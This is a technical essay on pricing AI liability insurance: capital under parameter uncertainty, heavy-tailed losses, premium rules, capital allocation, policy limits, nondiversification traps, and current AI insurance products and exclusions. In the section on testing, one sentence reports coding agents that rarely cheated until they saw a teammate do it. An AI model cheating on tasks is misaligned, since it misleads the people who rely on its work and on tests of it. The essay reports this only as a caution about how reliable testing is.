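An insurer can hold extra capital to allow for a poor estimate. Fröhlich and Weng (2016), in *Parameter uncertainty and reserve risk under Solvency II*, point out that the 99.5% figure is itself random, because a different claims record would have produced a different figure. They ask how to set capital so that the chance of a loss above it is 0.5% when this estimation error is included.

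They tested bootstrapping, which re-estimates the parameters on artificial versions of the data, and found that it missed the 99.5% target even in a simple normal model. Their method works backwards from the estimate to the true parameters that could have produced it, and it came close to the target.

Suppose the insurer in the running example has seen k losses from the assistant, knows that they are Pareto above $1 million, and estimates an alpha of 1. The usual capital is then $200 million. The chance that the next loss exceeds the usual capital, averaged over all the records of k losses the insurer might have had, is exactly (1 + ln(200)/k)^(−k). To reduce this chance to 0.5%, the insurer replaces ln(200) with k(200^(1/k) − 1) when it calculates the logarithm of its capital in millions of dollars.

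| Past losses | Chance that the next loss exceeds the usual capital | Capital for a true 0.5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.7% | $12.4 billion |
| 10 | 1.4% | $1.1 billion |
| 20 | 0.9% | $431 million |
| 100 | 0.6% | $231 million |

With 100 losses the correction is modest. With five it multiplies the capital by 62, and few customers would pay for that.

The correction also makes the expected loss infinite, however many losses the insurer has seen. This is because it allows for very small values of alpha, which makes the modelled tail fall more slowly than any power of the loss.

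*Parameter uncertainty for integrated risk capital calculations based on normally distributed subrisks* (2017) applies a stricter test to insurers with several risks. A method passes only if the capital it sets reaches the stated confidence level for each risk and for their sum. The paper assumes normal distributions, and Fröhlich and Weng set aside the possibility that the insurer has chosen the wrong family of distributions. For AI liability, choosing the wrong family may be a larger source of error than misestimating the parameters.

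### Borrowed distributions

Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes starting from a process that resembles the AI system and has plenty of data. For an AI-controlled warehouse robot, an analyst could start with the record of conventional robots. With a small probability ε, the model replaces the ordinary outcome with a draw from a heavy-tailed generalized Pareto distribution. Experts choose ε and the heaviness of the tail, then revise both as AI data arrive. Alternatively, Perrier suggests starting with the non-AI distribution unchanged, refitting it to each batch of AI data, and switching to a heavier-tailed family if the fit is poor.

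An insurer could treat a legal chatbot this way, starting from claims against human lawyers, which would give a reasonable first guess at ordinary claims. But the capital depends mainly on the tail that the experts add. Suppose no ordinary loss exceeds $10 million, while losses in the added tail start at $10 million and have a tail index of 1. If ε is 5%, the 99.5% VaR is $100 million. If ε is 1%, it is $20 million. If ε is 0.4%, the added tail lies beyond the 99.5% level and hardly affects the VaR.

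Claims data will correct a bad guess only slowly. Even if ε is 1%, there is a 37% chance that none of the first 100 claims comes from the added tail. The borrowed distribution would then appear to fit well, and the insurer might wrongly conclude that AI had added no new risk.

### Expert judgement and the nuclear record

Nuclear power is the usual example of insurers pricing a catastrophe without much data. Trout and colleagues say the pricing was "remarkably accurate" as early as the 1970s. Trout (2024) explains in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that nuclear accidents are too rare for claims statistics, so insurers model how accidents could happen and send specialised engineers to inspect the plants.

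*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives some evidence on how well this has worked. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that covers US plants' liability, inspects and rates each site and can add a surcharge to the site's premium. The ratings correlate with reports by the federal nuclear regulator and with a safety index that the industry usually keeps private. The business has also long been profitable.

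The correlation is good evidence that the inspectors can tell safer plants from more dangerous ones. It is much weaker evidence that premiums were right overall. The profits are also weak evidence of this, because an insurer that charges too much also makes money. Policy limits protected the pool from the worst losses, and the government backed losses above those limits under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, so even accurate premiums would be little evidence that anyone can estimate an uncapped tail.

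The nuclear pool also has a state-sanctioned monopoly, so it can recover a large loss from future premiums without rivals undercutting it. AI insurers compete, and the one with the lowest estimate of the capital it needs can offer the cheapest policy. If the true alpha is 1 and five insurers each estimate it from a separate sample of 20 large losses, the lowest of their five capital figures will typically be about a quarter of the correct one. Trout notes that insurers charge extra for uncertainty, probably to avoid this "winner's curse".

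AI insurers can copy nuclear insurers' inspections without copying their monopoly, but their inspectors' experience may go out of date sooner. Reactors of one design behave much the same for decades, while an engineer who studied a developer's coding agent last year may not know much about this year's version.

### Tests in place of claims

An insurer can safely make an AI system fail thousands of times, which it can't do with a reactor. Trout and colleagues want insurers to use scores from model evaluations as "quasi-actuarial data" in pricing, alongside red teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures. They cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted books from several companies' models. The results varied widely between models of similar capability, apparently because their safeguards differed. A test like that could help an insurer decide which of two developers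 should pay more.

Setting the premium itself is harder. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, writes the expected loss from a failure as

probability of failure × probability that a failure causes harm × average severity of the harm.

Model evaluations mostly address the first factor. An insurer can estimate the second by testing safeguards such as human approval. But severity depends on the customer's business and the courts, so an insurer can't predict what a jury would award a bereaved family by testing a chatbot.

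Showing that failures are rare also takes many tests. If a system passes 29 trials without a failure, the insurer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 10%. It takes 299 clean trials to get below 1% and 2,995 to get below 0.1%. Even at a 0.1% failure rate, an agent would fail 1,000 times in a million tasks. The trial counts assume independent trials that resemble ordinary use, whereas a red team looks for the hardest cases. Testing an agent alone can also mislead, as with the coding agents that rarely cheated until they saw a teammate do it.

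Srivastava would also have test results expire when the system changes. Each result would list the model, tools and permissions it depends on. A small change to one of these might require only a review, while a major change to the underlying model would invalidate any result that depended critically on it. Srivastava says that no part of this method has been tested empirically. The principle is sound, but it fits badly with a premium fixed for 12 months.

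### Pricing from an agent's activity log

Xu and colleagues tried to connect an agent's behaviour directly to dollar losses. They price one episode at a time, which consists of a customer, a task and a log of everything the agent did, called a trace. Their software scores each action for its irreversibility, the damage it could spread, uncertainty, timing and how clearly the agent caused it. The irreversibility score multiplies the rest, so an action with none, such as reading a file, scores zero. Further rules combine the score with the value of the customer's assets and the policy's terms to estimate the expected claim.

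In 25,000 simulated episodes from four types of customer, a single price for everyone who used the same product was wrong by an average of $17,700 per episode, and the trace-based price was wrong by $569. Under the single price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000–20,000 per episode, while some financial customers underpaid by up to $55,000.

The improvement is weak evidence that the price would be accurate for real claims, because no insurer paid any of these losses. The researchers used rules to calculate each "true" loss from the trace and the customer's details, and the trace-based price used the same information. The $569 error therefore measures how closely the price matches the losses calculated from those rules. Even if the rules set the loss from a deleted database at a tenth of what courts would award, the error would still be $569.

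Two checks address part of this problem. In the first, expert reviewers accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, though Xu and colleagues note that this confirms the labels and not the size of the losses. In the second, they used 1,000 real traces, mostly from coding tasks. They left out one type of customer at a time, set prices using the rest, and tested those prices on the omitted type. The error fell by 69% for financial customers, who numbered only 41, and by more than 90% for the other types. The loss amounts in this test still came from the rules.

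A separate test on 5,000 real coding runs is more informative about the scores. They achieved 0.64 at ranking the runs by danger, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That makes them useful, but far less precise than the $569 figure suggests.

More accurate prices also did not keep the simulated insurer solvent. It needed a large extra charge for tail losses, and the largest charge tested raised its solvency rate from 4.5% to 79.8%. The paper's theorem on how much data trace-based pricing needs assumes losses have a maximum. The required number of episodes rises with the fourth power of that maximum, so doubling the maximum can require 16 times as many episodes. Xu and colleagues present their results as a way to compare pricing policies, not as final rates.

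### Solvency without a known distribution

If no remedy reveals the tail of the loss distribution, an insurer might hope to learn it while in business. *Agnostic insurability of model classes* (Santhanam and Anantharam, 2012) shows when this is possible. In its model, the insurer knows only that the loss distribution belongs to a given class. The insurer may observe losses for as long as it likes before selling cover, but it must eventually start and can then never stop. Each period, it sets a premium based on past losses and then pays the next loss in full, with no policy limit. The class is insurable if the insurer can make its probability of ever going bankrupt as small as it wants, whichever distribution in the class is the true one.

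They proved that this is possible if and only if the class contains no "deceptive" distribution. A distribution is deceptive if others in the class look almost identical to it in the data but have arbitrarily larger extreme losses.

Knowing that the average loss is finite is not enough to price cover from past claims. An insurer might see no losses in 1,000 periods and then start selling cover. The true distribution might produce a loss in one period out of 100,000, and that loss could exceed all the premiums collected by then. The average loss would still be finite, but the first 1,000 periods would have given almost no hint that such a loss was possible.

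Some classes do pass. If losses are equally likely to be any whole number between two unknown limits, the insurer can wait a while and then charge twice the largest loss so far. The Pareto family in the running example also passes, even when alpha is below 1, because two such distributions can look alike only if their tail indices are close. So an insurer can survive an infinite mean if it is sure of the tail's shape, but may not survive if it is sure only that the mean is finite. A lookalike model fails if it allows both no added tail and a rare added tail of any heaviness.

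Even the favourable cases should do little to reassure AI insurers, because the theorem assumes that customers accept any finite premium and that the loss distribution never changes.

Srivastava concludes that an organisation should report a VaR or an ES only if it can defend a loss distribution. Otherwise it should describe a severe but plausible scenario, list the assumptions and state the loss, without attaching a probability. This is more honest than a 99.5% figure based on 20 claims, but European insurers have to produce the figure. They can make it depend less on the tail by setting a policy limit. With a limit of $25 million, the assistant's 99.5% VaR is $25 million at every tail index between 0.56 and 1.44.

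## Turning capital into a premium

After working out its capital for the chat assistant, an insurer still has to set a price higher than the expected loss. Awiszus and colleagues point out that if an insurer charges only the expected loss, the chance that a year's claims exceed its premiums approaches 50% as the pool of customers grows. Over enough years the insurer is certain to go bankrupt, however much capital it starts with. Actuaries have several rules for setting the extra charge, but some of them cannot be used when losses are heavy-tailed.

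### Premium rules

In the table, E[L] is the expected loss, and the insurer chooses θ, a, λ, μ and r.

| Rule | Premium before expenses | Tail index needed for a finite premium |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss plus a percentage | (1 + θ) × E[L] | Above 1 |
| Standard deviation | E[L] + a × standard deviation | Above 2 |
| Variance | E[L] + a × variance | Above 2 |
| Exponential | (1/a) × ln E[exp(aL)] | No power law qualifies |
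| Wang transform | E[L] after raising the chance of large losses by an amount set by λ | Above 1 |
| Multiple of ES | (1 + μ) × ES_p | Above 1 |
| Cost of capital | E[L] + r × (VaR_p − E[L]) | Above 1 |

Adding a percentage to the expected loss is simple, but it gives a product that costs exactly $2 million every year the same premium as the chat assistant at alpha = 2. The standard-deviation rule separates the two products, but its premium is infinite when the tail index is 2 or less, and nearly all estimates for cyber and operational losses fall in that range. The exponential rule gives an infinite premium even for lognormal losses.

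The Wang transform, named after the actuary Shaun Wang, replaces each probability P(L > x) with

Φ(Φ⁻¹(P(L > x)) + λ),

where Φ is the normal distribution function, and then takes the expected loss as usual. Take the small developer from the first section, with ten equally likely outcomes and an expected loss of $3 million. With λ = 0.5, the chance of losing more than nothing rises from 50% to 69%, of losing more than $1 million from 30% to 49%, of losing more than $2 million from 20% to 37%, and of losing more than $6 million from 10% to 22%. The premium in millions of dollars is the sum of each step in the loss times its new probability:

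0.69 × 1 + 0.49 × 1 + 0.37 × 4 + 0.22 × 14 = 5.7.

The transform raises the probability of the worst outcome by the largest proportion. For a Pareto loss, it raises the tail probabilities but leaves the tail index unchanged, so the premium is finite exactly when the expected loss is finite.

An insurer could get a finite premium at any tail index by charging a fixed share of VaR and leaving out the expected loss, but with an infinite mean, average claims would eventually exceed any finite premium. For the assistant at alpha = 0.7, which has an infinite mean, 10% of the 99.5% VaR is $194 million.

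### The chat assistant's premium

The cost-of-capital rule fits best with the way regulators set capital. With capital at the 99.5% VaR less the expected loss, and investors who want 10% a year, the assistant's premium before expenses is as follows:

| Tail index (alpha) | Expected loss ($ million) | Capital ($ million) | Premium ($ million) | Premium divided by expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
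| 3 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 12.1 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 31.2 | 6.1 | 2.0 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 112.5 | 22.3 | 2.0 |
| 1.01 | 101 | 88.8 | 109.9 | 1.1 |
| 1 or less | Infinite | – | None without a cap | – |

The capital falls as alpha drops from 1.1 to 1.01, even though the risk increases, because the expected loss grows faster than VaR. Below an alpha of about 1.005, the expected loss exceeds VaR, so the formula gives negative capital and a premium below the expected loss. Using the 0.5% ES instead of VaR avoids this but raises the premium to $13 million at alpha = 1.5 and $146 million at alpha = 1.1.

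The 10% rate is also debatable. Busse and colleagues use 15% before tax, which leaves shareholders with roughly 10% after tax. At alpha = 1.5, the 15% rate makes the premium $7.7 million, while the EU's new 4.75% rate for valuing liabilities would make it $4.5 million.

Time may matter more, because investors want a return for each year their money backs the policy. If a lawsuit took five years and the insurer had to hold the full $31.2 million throughout, the premium at alpha = 1.5 would be $18.6 million before any investment income. In practice, the insurer could release some capital as the facts of the case emerged.

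### Dividing the capital among products

An insurer with several products holds capital against their total loss and has to decide how much of its cost each product should bear. The usual method, Euler allocation, applies to any risk measure that doubles when all losses double, as VaR and ES both do. It asks how fast total capital rises when one product's business grows slightly, and multiplies that rate by the product's size. The results always add up to the total. In terms of losses, a product's share is

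- for VaR, its average loss in outcomes where the total loss equals the VaR;
- for ES, its average loss in the worst fraction p of outcomes.

Suppose the insurer covers the chat assistant, the coding agent, and a translation tool built on another company's model. There are ten equally likely outcomes, with losses in millions of dollars:

| Outcome | Assistant | Coding agent | Translation tool | Total |
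|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 9 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 14 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 22 |

Taken alone, each of the three products has an expected loss of $2 million and a 20% ES of $8 million. The 20% ES of the total is the average of outcomes 9 and 10, or $18 million, of which the assistant and the coding agent account for $8 million each and the translation tool for $2 million. After subtracting expected losses, the insurer holds $6 million of capital for each of the first two and none for the third. At a 10% cost of capital, the premiums are $2.6 million, $2.6 million and $2 million. The assistant and the coding agent cost more to insure because their large losses occur in the same outcomes, which are the ones the insurer holds capital to cover.

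The shares are erratic with VaR. The total's 20% VaR is $10 million, the loss in outcome 8, so the translation tool's share is the whole amount and the other two products' shares are zero, even though the tool's VaR alone would be only $2 million. The total's 10% VaR is the loss in outcome 9, and the shares become $6 million, $6 million and $2 million. Real models use thousands of simulated outcomes, and actuaries average over those close to the VaR, which makes these changes less abrupt. With ES, no product's share can exceed the ES it would have alone.

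The difference is far larger for customers who share a foundation model. In the earlier example of 100,000 customers, the model had a 0.4% yearly chance of failing and causing a $50,000 claim for every customer. Each customer's expected loss was about $700, and its share of the 0.5% ES is about $40,100. At a 10% cost of capital, the premium is about $4,600. The earlier figure of $4,700 counted the whole ES as capital. A new customer with the same chances of a claim but an unrelated model would still have an average loss of about $700 in the insurer's worst years, so its premium would also be about $700. That premium would rise as more customers using the second model joined.

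An insurer that used VaR would miss the distinction. The original book's 99.5% VaR is $550 per customer, which is less than the expected loss, so the formula gives a premium of about $680.

### Proposed formulas for AI products

Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki (2021), in *Algorithmic Insurance*, price liability cover for software that makes yes-or-no decisions. If C is what the insurer pays in a year after applying the policy limits, their premium is

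(1 + μ) × E[C] + r × (ES_p of C − E[C]).

The first term covers expected payments, administration and profit, and the second is the cost of capital. Their case study is software that flags mammograms for follow-up, with μ at 15%, r at 6% and p at 5%. There is no record of lawsuits over such software, so they built 1,000 scenarios from malpractice statistics and treatment costs. They assumed that 2% of missed cancers lead to a paid claim, with a starting cost of $250,000 in routine screening and $500,000 in diagnostic testing.

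| | Screening | Diagnostic testing |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations a year | 50,000 | 6,000 |
| Patients with cancer | 0.8% | 15% |
| 5% ES of the yearly loss, including follow-up costs | $22.0 million | $10.0 million |
| Insurer's expected payments | About $1.08 million | About $0.28 million |
| Premium | About $1.34 million | About $0.34 million |
| Premium above expected payments | 24% | 20% |

These loadings are close to the 22–32% that American malpractice insurers charge, and much lower than the 104% for the chat assistant at alpha = 1.5. They are lower partly because the policy pays at most $1 million per claim and $3 million a year. Without these limits, the screening service's liability losses in the worst 5% of scenarios average 7.4 times their expected value, so the same formula would give a loading of about 53%.

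The policy also specifies how the developer must set up the software. The program gives each mammogram a score and flags those above a threshold. In diagnostic testing, the program flags 12% of examinations and finds 61% of cancers at the threshold that maximises accuracy. At the threshold that minimises ES, it flags 71% and finds 98%, and switching to this threshold cuts the ES of the yearly loss by three-quarters. The insurer would require the second threshold, check decision logs to confirm that it was used, and refuse claims arising from decisions made at any other threshold.

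Such a requirement can also cost a developer more than it saves. In screening, a developer that had already chosen its threshold to minimise expected loss was worse off with insurance by 4.2% of ES, because of the extra follow-up examinations. Developers that already used the required threshold gained 7–8% of ES. That gain comes entirely from a lower capital requirement. AI developers have no such requirement, so Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki borrowed one from bank regulation. Under this calculation, a developer that held no capital against lawsuits would pay the loading and gain nothing in return.

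The approach suits products with one adjustable setting and known costs for each type of error, and a chat assistant has neither. The formula would still work for a chat assistant, but the insurer would have to supply the distribution of C, which is the hard part. The case study also covers one organisation at a time, so it leaves out the risk that one fault affects many customers.

Trout and colleagues propose a broader formula that would apply to any AI agent:

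premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin).

The first three factors give the expected loss, the next two adjust it for the system's design and the customer's industry, and the last accounts for accumulation risk. For example, suppose an agent performs 5 million tasks a year, one task in a million leads to a claim, and the average claim costs $200,000. The expected loss is $1 million. With a 20% discount for good safeguards, a 50% surcharge for a customer in finance, an accumulation factor of 1.2 and a 10% profit margin, the premium is $1.6 million.

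Premium adjustments in other lines of insurance give some idea of how large the system factor could be. Nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports, and cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. Nothing comparable exists for the accumulation factor, where Trout and colleagues say uncertainty is greatest and traditional actuarial methods help least. They consider accumulation risk low or manageable through exclusions for now, but expect that to change quickly.

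A single accumulation factor is also wrong for this risk, because the right factor depends on who else the insurer covers and changes with every policy sold. The two customers with an expected loss of $700 would need factors of about 6.6 and 1, although their systems differ only in whose model they use. The formula also has no separate charge for capital, so two products with the same expected loss but very different tails have the same premium unless the insurer adjusts another factor.

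*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), which simulates how firms adopt AI, gives numerical values for its loadings. Its premium combines expected loss, a charge for losses under stress, and expenses, with adjustments for the AI vendor and for how heavily the firm depends on AI. The simulation multiplies the stress charge by 2.56 and applies an overall pricing multiplier of 2.95. An insurer could not use these values as rates because they were chosen for a simulation.

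### Separate prices for separate kinds of risk

Cyber insurance researchers have tried to price losses from shared causes directly instead of adding a factor at the end. Awiszus and colleagues use a different method for each of three kinds of loss: idiosyncratic losses, which strike one company alone; systematic losses, which have a shared cause; and systemic losses, which spread from company to company.

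To separate the systematic and idiosyncratic parts of a loss, an actuary calculates each customer's expected loss given the shared cause. This is the systematic part, and in the foundation-model example it is $500 in an ordinary year and $50,000 in a failure year. The idiosyncratic part is the difference between the customer's actual loss and this expected loss. It averages zero and mostly cancels out in a large pool, so a small loading based on its variance or standard deviation is enough.

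Pooling does nothing for the systematic part, so its price comes from financial mathematics:

1. Find traded investments whose gains would offset as much of the loss as possible.
2. Charge what those investments cost.
3. Apply a risk measure such as VaR or ES to the loss that remains, and add the result to the premium.

An insurer of AI risk would find little to buy in step 1. It could bet against the shares of a model provider, which might fall after a serious failure, but share prices move for many other reasons, so nearly all of the loss would remain for step 3. At a failure probability of 0.4%, the 0.5% VaR of the systematic part is $500, which is less than the expected loss, and the ES is $40,100, which is an absurd premium for $50,000 of cover. The ES is so high because step 3 puts the whole risk measure into the premium, while the cost-of-capital rule adds only a yearly return on it.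 An insurer using this method would need a much milder risk measure, and the choice of measure would then largely determine the price.

For systemic losses, Awiszus and colleagues suggest set-valued risk measures, which give every acceptable combination of capital across a group of connected companies instead of a single figure. To use one for AI agents that pass faults to each other, an insurer would have to know which customers' agents interact. The researchers say that current industry practice does not yet address the full complexity of cyber risk.

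### What buyers will pay

A sound premium is useless if nobody will pay it. Kousky and Cooke (2009), in *The Unholy Trinity*, show how little correlation it can take to reach that point. Their insurer covers 10,000 homes against disaster, each with a 1% yearly chance of a claim, and must be able to pay all claims in all but 0.5% of years. With N policies, a claim probability c and a correlation ρ between any two policies, it has to charge

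1 + 2.58 × √((1 − c)(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/(Nc))

times the expected loss, if the total is roughly normal.

To find out who would buy, the study assumes that homeowners value wealth by its logarithm, a standard way to represent dislike of risk. A homeowner with a share s of their wealth at risk would then pay at most (1 − (1 − s)^c)/(cs) times the expected loss. The premium also cannot exceed the wealth they hold outside the house. The last column below, which is not from the study, shows the price if investors supply the capital for a 10% return.

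| Correlation | Price divided by expected loss | Share of wealth at risk for which buying makes sense | Price with outside capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.26 | 38–99% | 1.03 |
| 0.001 | 1.85 | 76–98% | 1.08 |
| 0.01 | 3.58 | None | 1.26 |

A correlation of 0.001 is too small to detect in ordinary claims data, but it more than triples the loading. At 0.01, the loading is so high that no homeowner should buy the insurance.

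The study's conclusion depends on the insurer covering a bad year from premiums alone. At a correlation of 0.01, an insurer that can raise money from investors needs to charge only 1.26 times the expected loss, which many homeowners would accept. Small correlations therefore threaten such insurers less than the study suggests.

Heavy tails alone have a similar effect. For 100 independent products with a tail index of 1.5, an insurer that relied only on premiums would have to charge about 3.4 times the expected loss, compared with about 1.2 times if it had outside capital. If the products' losses rise and fall together, those figures become 11.4 and 2.0, and adding more products doesn't lower them.

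Reinsurance offers limited help because weak correlations between policies become strong correlations between portfolios. Kousky and Cooke found that flood claims had an average correlation of 0.04 between pairs of American counties, 0.23 between random groups of 100 counties, and 0.71 between groups of 500. In the foundation-model example, any two customers' losses have a correlation of 0.28. If two insurers each had just 100 such customers, their total losses would have a correlation of 0.97, so a reinsurer that covered both would gain almost nothing from diversification.

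Competition may still keep premiums too low for a time. In the United States, guarantee funds pay many claims against failed insurers, so customers have little reason to avoid a cheap insurer that might fail. Kousky and Cooke cite evidence that property and liability insurers' premiums tend to grow excessively in the year before they fail. An insurer that charged $680 for the foundation-model cover would win customers from one that charged $4,600, and its accounts would look better in every year without a failure.

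The homeowners' formula also suggests which developers would buy insurance at a high price. Suppose a company with $131 billion, the amount Anthropic has on hand, faces a 1% chance of a $1.5 billion loss. If the $131 billion were its entire wealth, it should pay no more than 0.6% above the expected loss. A start-up with 90% of its wealth at risk should pay up to 2.5 times the expected loss. That would be enough to insure the chat assistant at a tail index of 1.5, but far less than the 6.6 times needed for a customer whose claims arrive in the same year as everyone else's. The formula leaves out that companies also buy liability insurance because customers or lenders insist on it.

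## Policy limits, exclusions and who pays above them

At a tail index of 0.7, no premium is high enough to cover the chat assistant's whole loss, because the expected loss is infinite. A policy limit caps what the insurer will pay under a policy, so the insurer has a finite payment to price. Someone else has to bear any loss above the limit.

### What a limit does to the price

An insurer pays the tenth million dollars of a loss only in years when the loss gets that far. Its expected payment is therefore the chance that the loss reaches each amount, added up over all amounts from zero to the limit. For a limit of M million dollars and any alpha other than 1, this comes to

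1 + (M^(1 − alpha) − 1)/(1 − alpha).

The table uses alpha = 0.7, with premiums from the cost-of-capital rule at a 10% return.

| Policy limit ($ million) | Chance that the loss exceeds it | Expected payment ($ million) | 99.5% VaR ($ million) | Premium ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.5% | 8.4 | 50 | 12.6 |
| 300 | 1.8% | 16.1 | 300 | 44.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 24.1 | 1,000 | 121.7 |
| None | – | Infinite | 1,937 | None |

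Raising the limit from $50 million to $1 billion triples the expected payment but multiplies the capital by 20 and the premium by almost 10. The cost of capital makes up a third of the premium at the lowest limit and four-fifths at the highest.

A low limit also reduces the cost of misestimating alpha. If the true alpha is 1.5, the $50 million policy should cost $5.9 million, about half its price in the table, and the $1 billion policy should cost $6.1 million, a twentieth of its table price. An insurer with 20 past losses could easily confuse 1.5 with the alpha used in the table, so it can quote a sensible price for the smaller policy but can hardly do so for the larger one.

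The developer bears any loss the policy does not pay. At alpha = 0.7, the median loss among those above $50 million is $135 million, so a developer with a $50 million policy limit would owe $85 million of that loss.

A developer that wants more cover usually buys it in layers from different insurers. The insurer of the layer from $50 million to $300 million would pay an expected $7.7 million a year and could pay up to $250 million. *Asymptotic Analysis of Optimal Diversification in Catastrophe Risk Pooling* (2025) studies pools of such layers, each starting at a set multiple of the loss's VaR.

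VaR can entirely leave out the risk in a very high layer. For example, a layer that covers the $1.9 billion above the assistant's uncapped VaR of $1.9 billion has a 99.5% VaR of zero but a 0.5% ES of $1.5 billion.

### The nondiversification trap

Pooling can greatly reduce the VaR per policy when policy limits are small, even if the underlying losses have infinite means. At alpha = 0.7, a single policy with a $50 million limit has a VaR of $50 million. In a pool of 100 independent policies with that limit, the VaR per policy falls to about $12 million. Pooling can't raise the VaR per policy as long as each policy's own VaR equals its limit, because the insurer never owes more than the sum of the limits.

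That protection disappears when the limit is higher than the VaR. Pooling uncapped losses with infinite means always raises VaR, and *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* proves that capped losses can still favour not diversifying if the cap is high enough. With a limit of $10 billion and alpha = 0.7, the 99.5% VaR per policy is roughly as follows:

| Independent policies in the pool | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 100 |
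|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR per policy ($ billion) | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

With two or three policies, the VaR of the total is still below $10 billion, so the limit doesn't affect it and pooling increases the capital required, just as it would without a limit. With four to ten policies, the VaR of the total is close to one full limit. Adding policies then spreads about the same $10 billion over more of them, and pooling starts to save capital at six policies.

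If ten insurers each covered one such policy and shared all their losses equally, each would need $1.0 billion of capital instead of $1.9 billion. But an insurer that shares with only one or two others needs more capital than it would alone, so none wants to go first. Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden (2009), in *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets*, call this a nondiversification trap. In their model, insurers may refuse to cover catastrophes or to join a reinsurance market, even though the market has enough capacity to share the risk fully. The trap can arise when losses have heavy tails and insurers have limited liability, so their owners can't lose more than they have invested. A central agency could help by getting enough insurers to join at the same time.

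In the ten-insurer example, the choice of VaR causes the problem. Chen and Wang note that insurers who measure risk by ES prefer to diversify when losses are bounded. One policy with the $10 billion limit has a 0.5% ES of $6.0 billion, and every larger pool has a lower ES per policy. But changing the capital rule would not remove every such trap, because Ibragimov and colleagues derive one from limited liability.

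The public has more to gain than insurers do when insurers share large claims. *Risk in a large claims insurance market with bipartite graph structure* (2014) models reinsurers that share such claims. If claims have infinite means, a single reinsurer may do better by concentrating on a few of them, but in this model sharing never increases the unpaid losses that fall on society. For example, one insurer with $2 billion of capital would leave $2 billion of a $4 billion loss unpaid, but two such insurers sharing the loss could pay all of it.

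### What insurers sell

The trap is not yet a practical problem for AI insurance, because the policies on sale are so small. Leung and colleagues and CSIS describe these products, among others:

| Seller | What the policy covers | Published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Armilla, backed by the insurers Chaucer and Axis Capital | Errors, hallucinations and underperformance of AI systems | Up to $25 million |
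| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | Failures of AI agents | Up to $50 million, with an audit against the company's own standard |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over a company's use of generative AI | On sale since January 2026 |
| Munich Re (aiSure) | A model that performs below an agreed level | On sale since 2018, with a limit on each guarantee |
| AXA XL, as an addition to its cyber policy | Data poisoning, infringement of usage rights, breaches of the EU's AI Act | Only for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models |
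| Coalition, as an addition to its cyber policy | The cost of responding to a deepfake | Announced in December 2025 |

The AXA XL terms exclude businesses that only use a service such as ChatGPT, and these are the most numerous potential customers. Munich Re's product is closer to a warranty than to liability insurance. It backs an AI seller's promise to its customers about accuracy, so a payment depends on a measured error rate instead of a jury's view of an injury. Its losses are therefore much easier to price than those of the chat assistant.

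Leung and colleagues compared AI threats with insurance products and found a published position for 461 of 1,430 combinations. Insurers offered explicit cover in 53% of these, excluded the threat in 20%, and left the matter unclear in 28%. The researchers call the 53% an upper bound, because a policy's wording may be narrower than its marketing. The cover on offer also doesn't match actual incidents. Seven products cover model drift, the slow decline in accuracy as conditions change, but a companion study of 3,054 incidents found none involving it. Only three products cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat.

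Demand for AI cover seems strong. In a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, over 90% wanted cover for AI threats, and more than two-thirds would pay at least 10% extra for it. But buyers expecting a 10% surcharge might be unwilling to pay the chat assistant's price at alpha = 0.7, which is $12.6 million for $50 million of cover.

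Large developers have fewer options. OpenAI's reported $300 million of cover is well above what the specialists offer, but CSIS puts the cover available to leading AI companies at about a tenth of what they need. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered setting up captives, which are insurers that a business owns to insure itself. A captive sets money aside for claims, but all its capital comes from the developer, so the developer bears all the risk unless the captive finds a reinsurer.

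### What insurers exclude

Ordinary policies that never mention AI may also cover some AI claims, and insurers have begun to exclude them. Many American insurers build their general liability policies from standard forms written by the Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) includes Verisk's summary of them.

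| Form | Harm that it excludes if the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under the separate cover for products and completed work |

For the chat assistant's developer, the first form would remove cover for a wrongful-death suit and a defamation suit. That form would make little difference to a claim that the coding agent had cost a customer money, because general liability policies don't normally cover purely financial losses. Such claims belong under professional liability or technology policies, which have their own exclusions.

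According to Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, the forms define generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data and can create content or responses. That covers almost any modern chatbot or agent. Lyons expects disputes over how broadly "arising out of" applies. For example, if a person asked a chatbot for advice, checked it with a doctor and was still harmed, a court would have to decide whether the injury arose out of AI.

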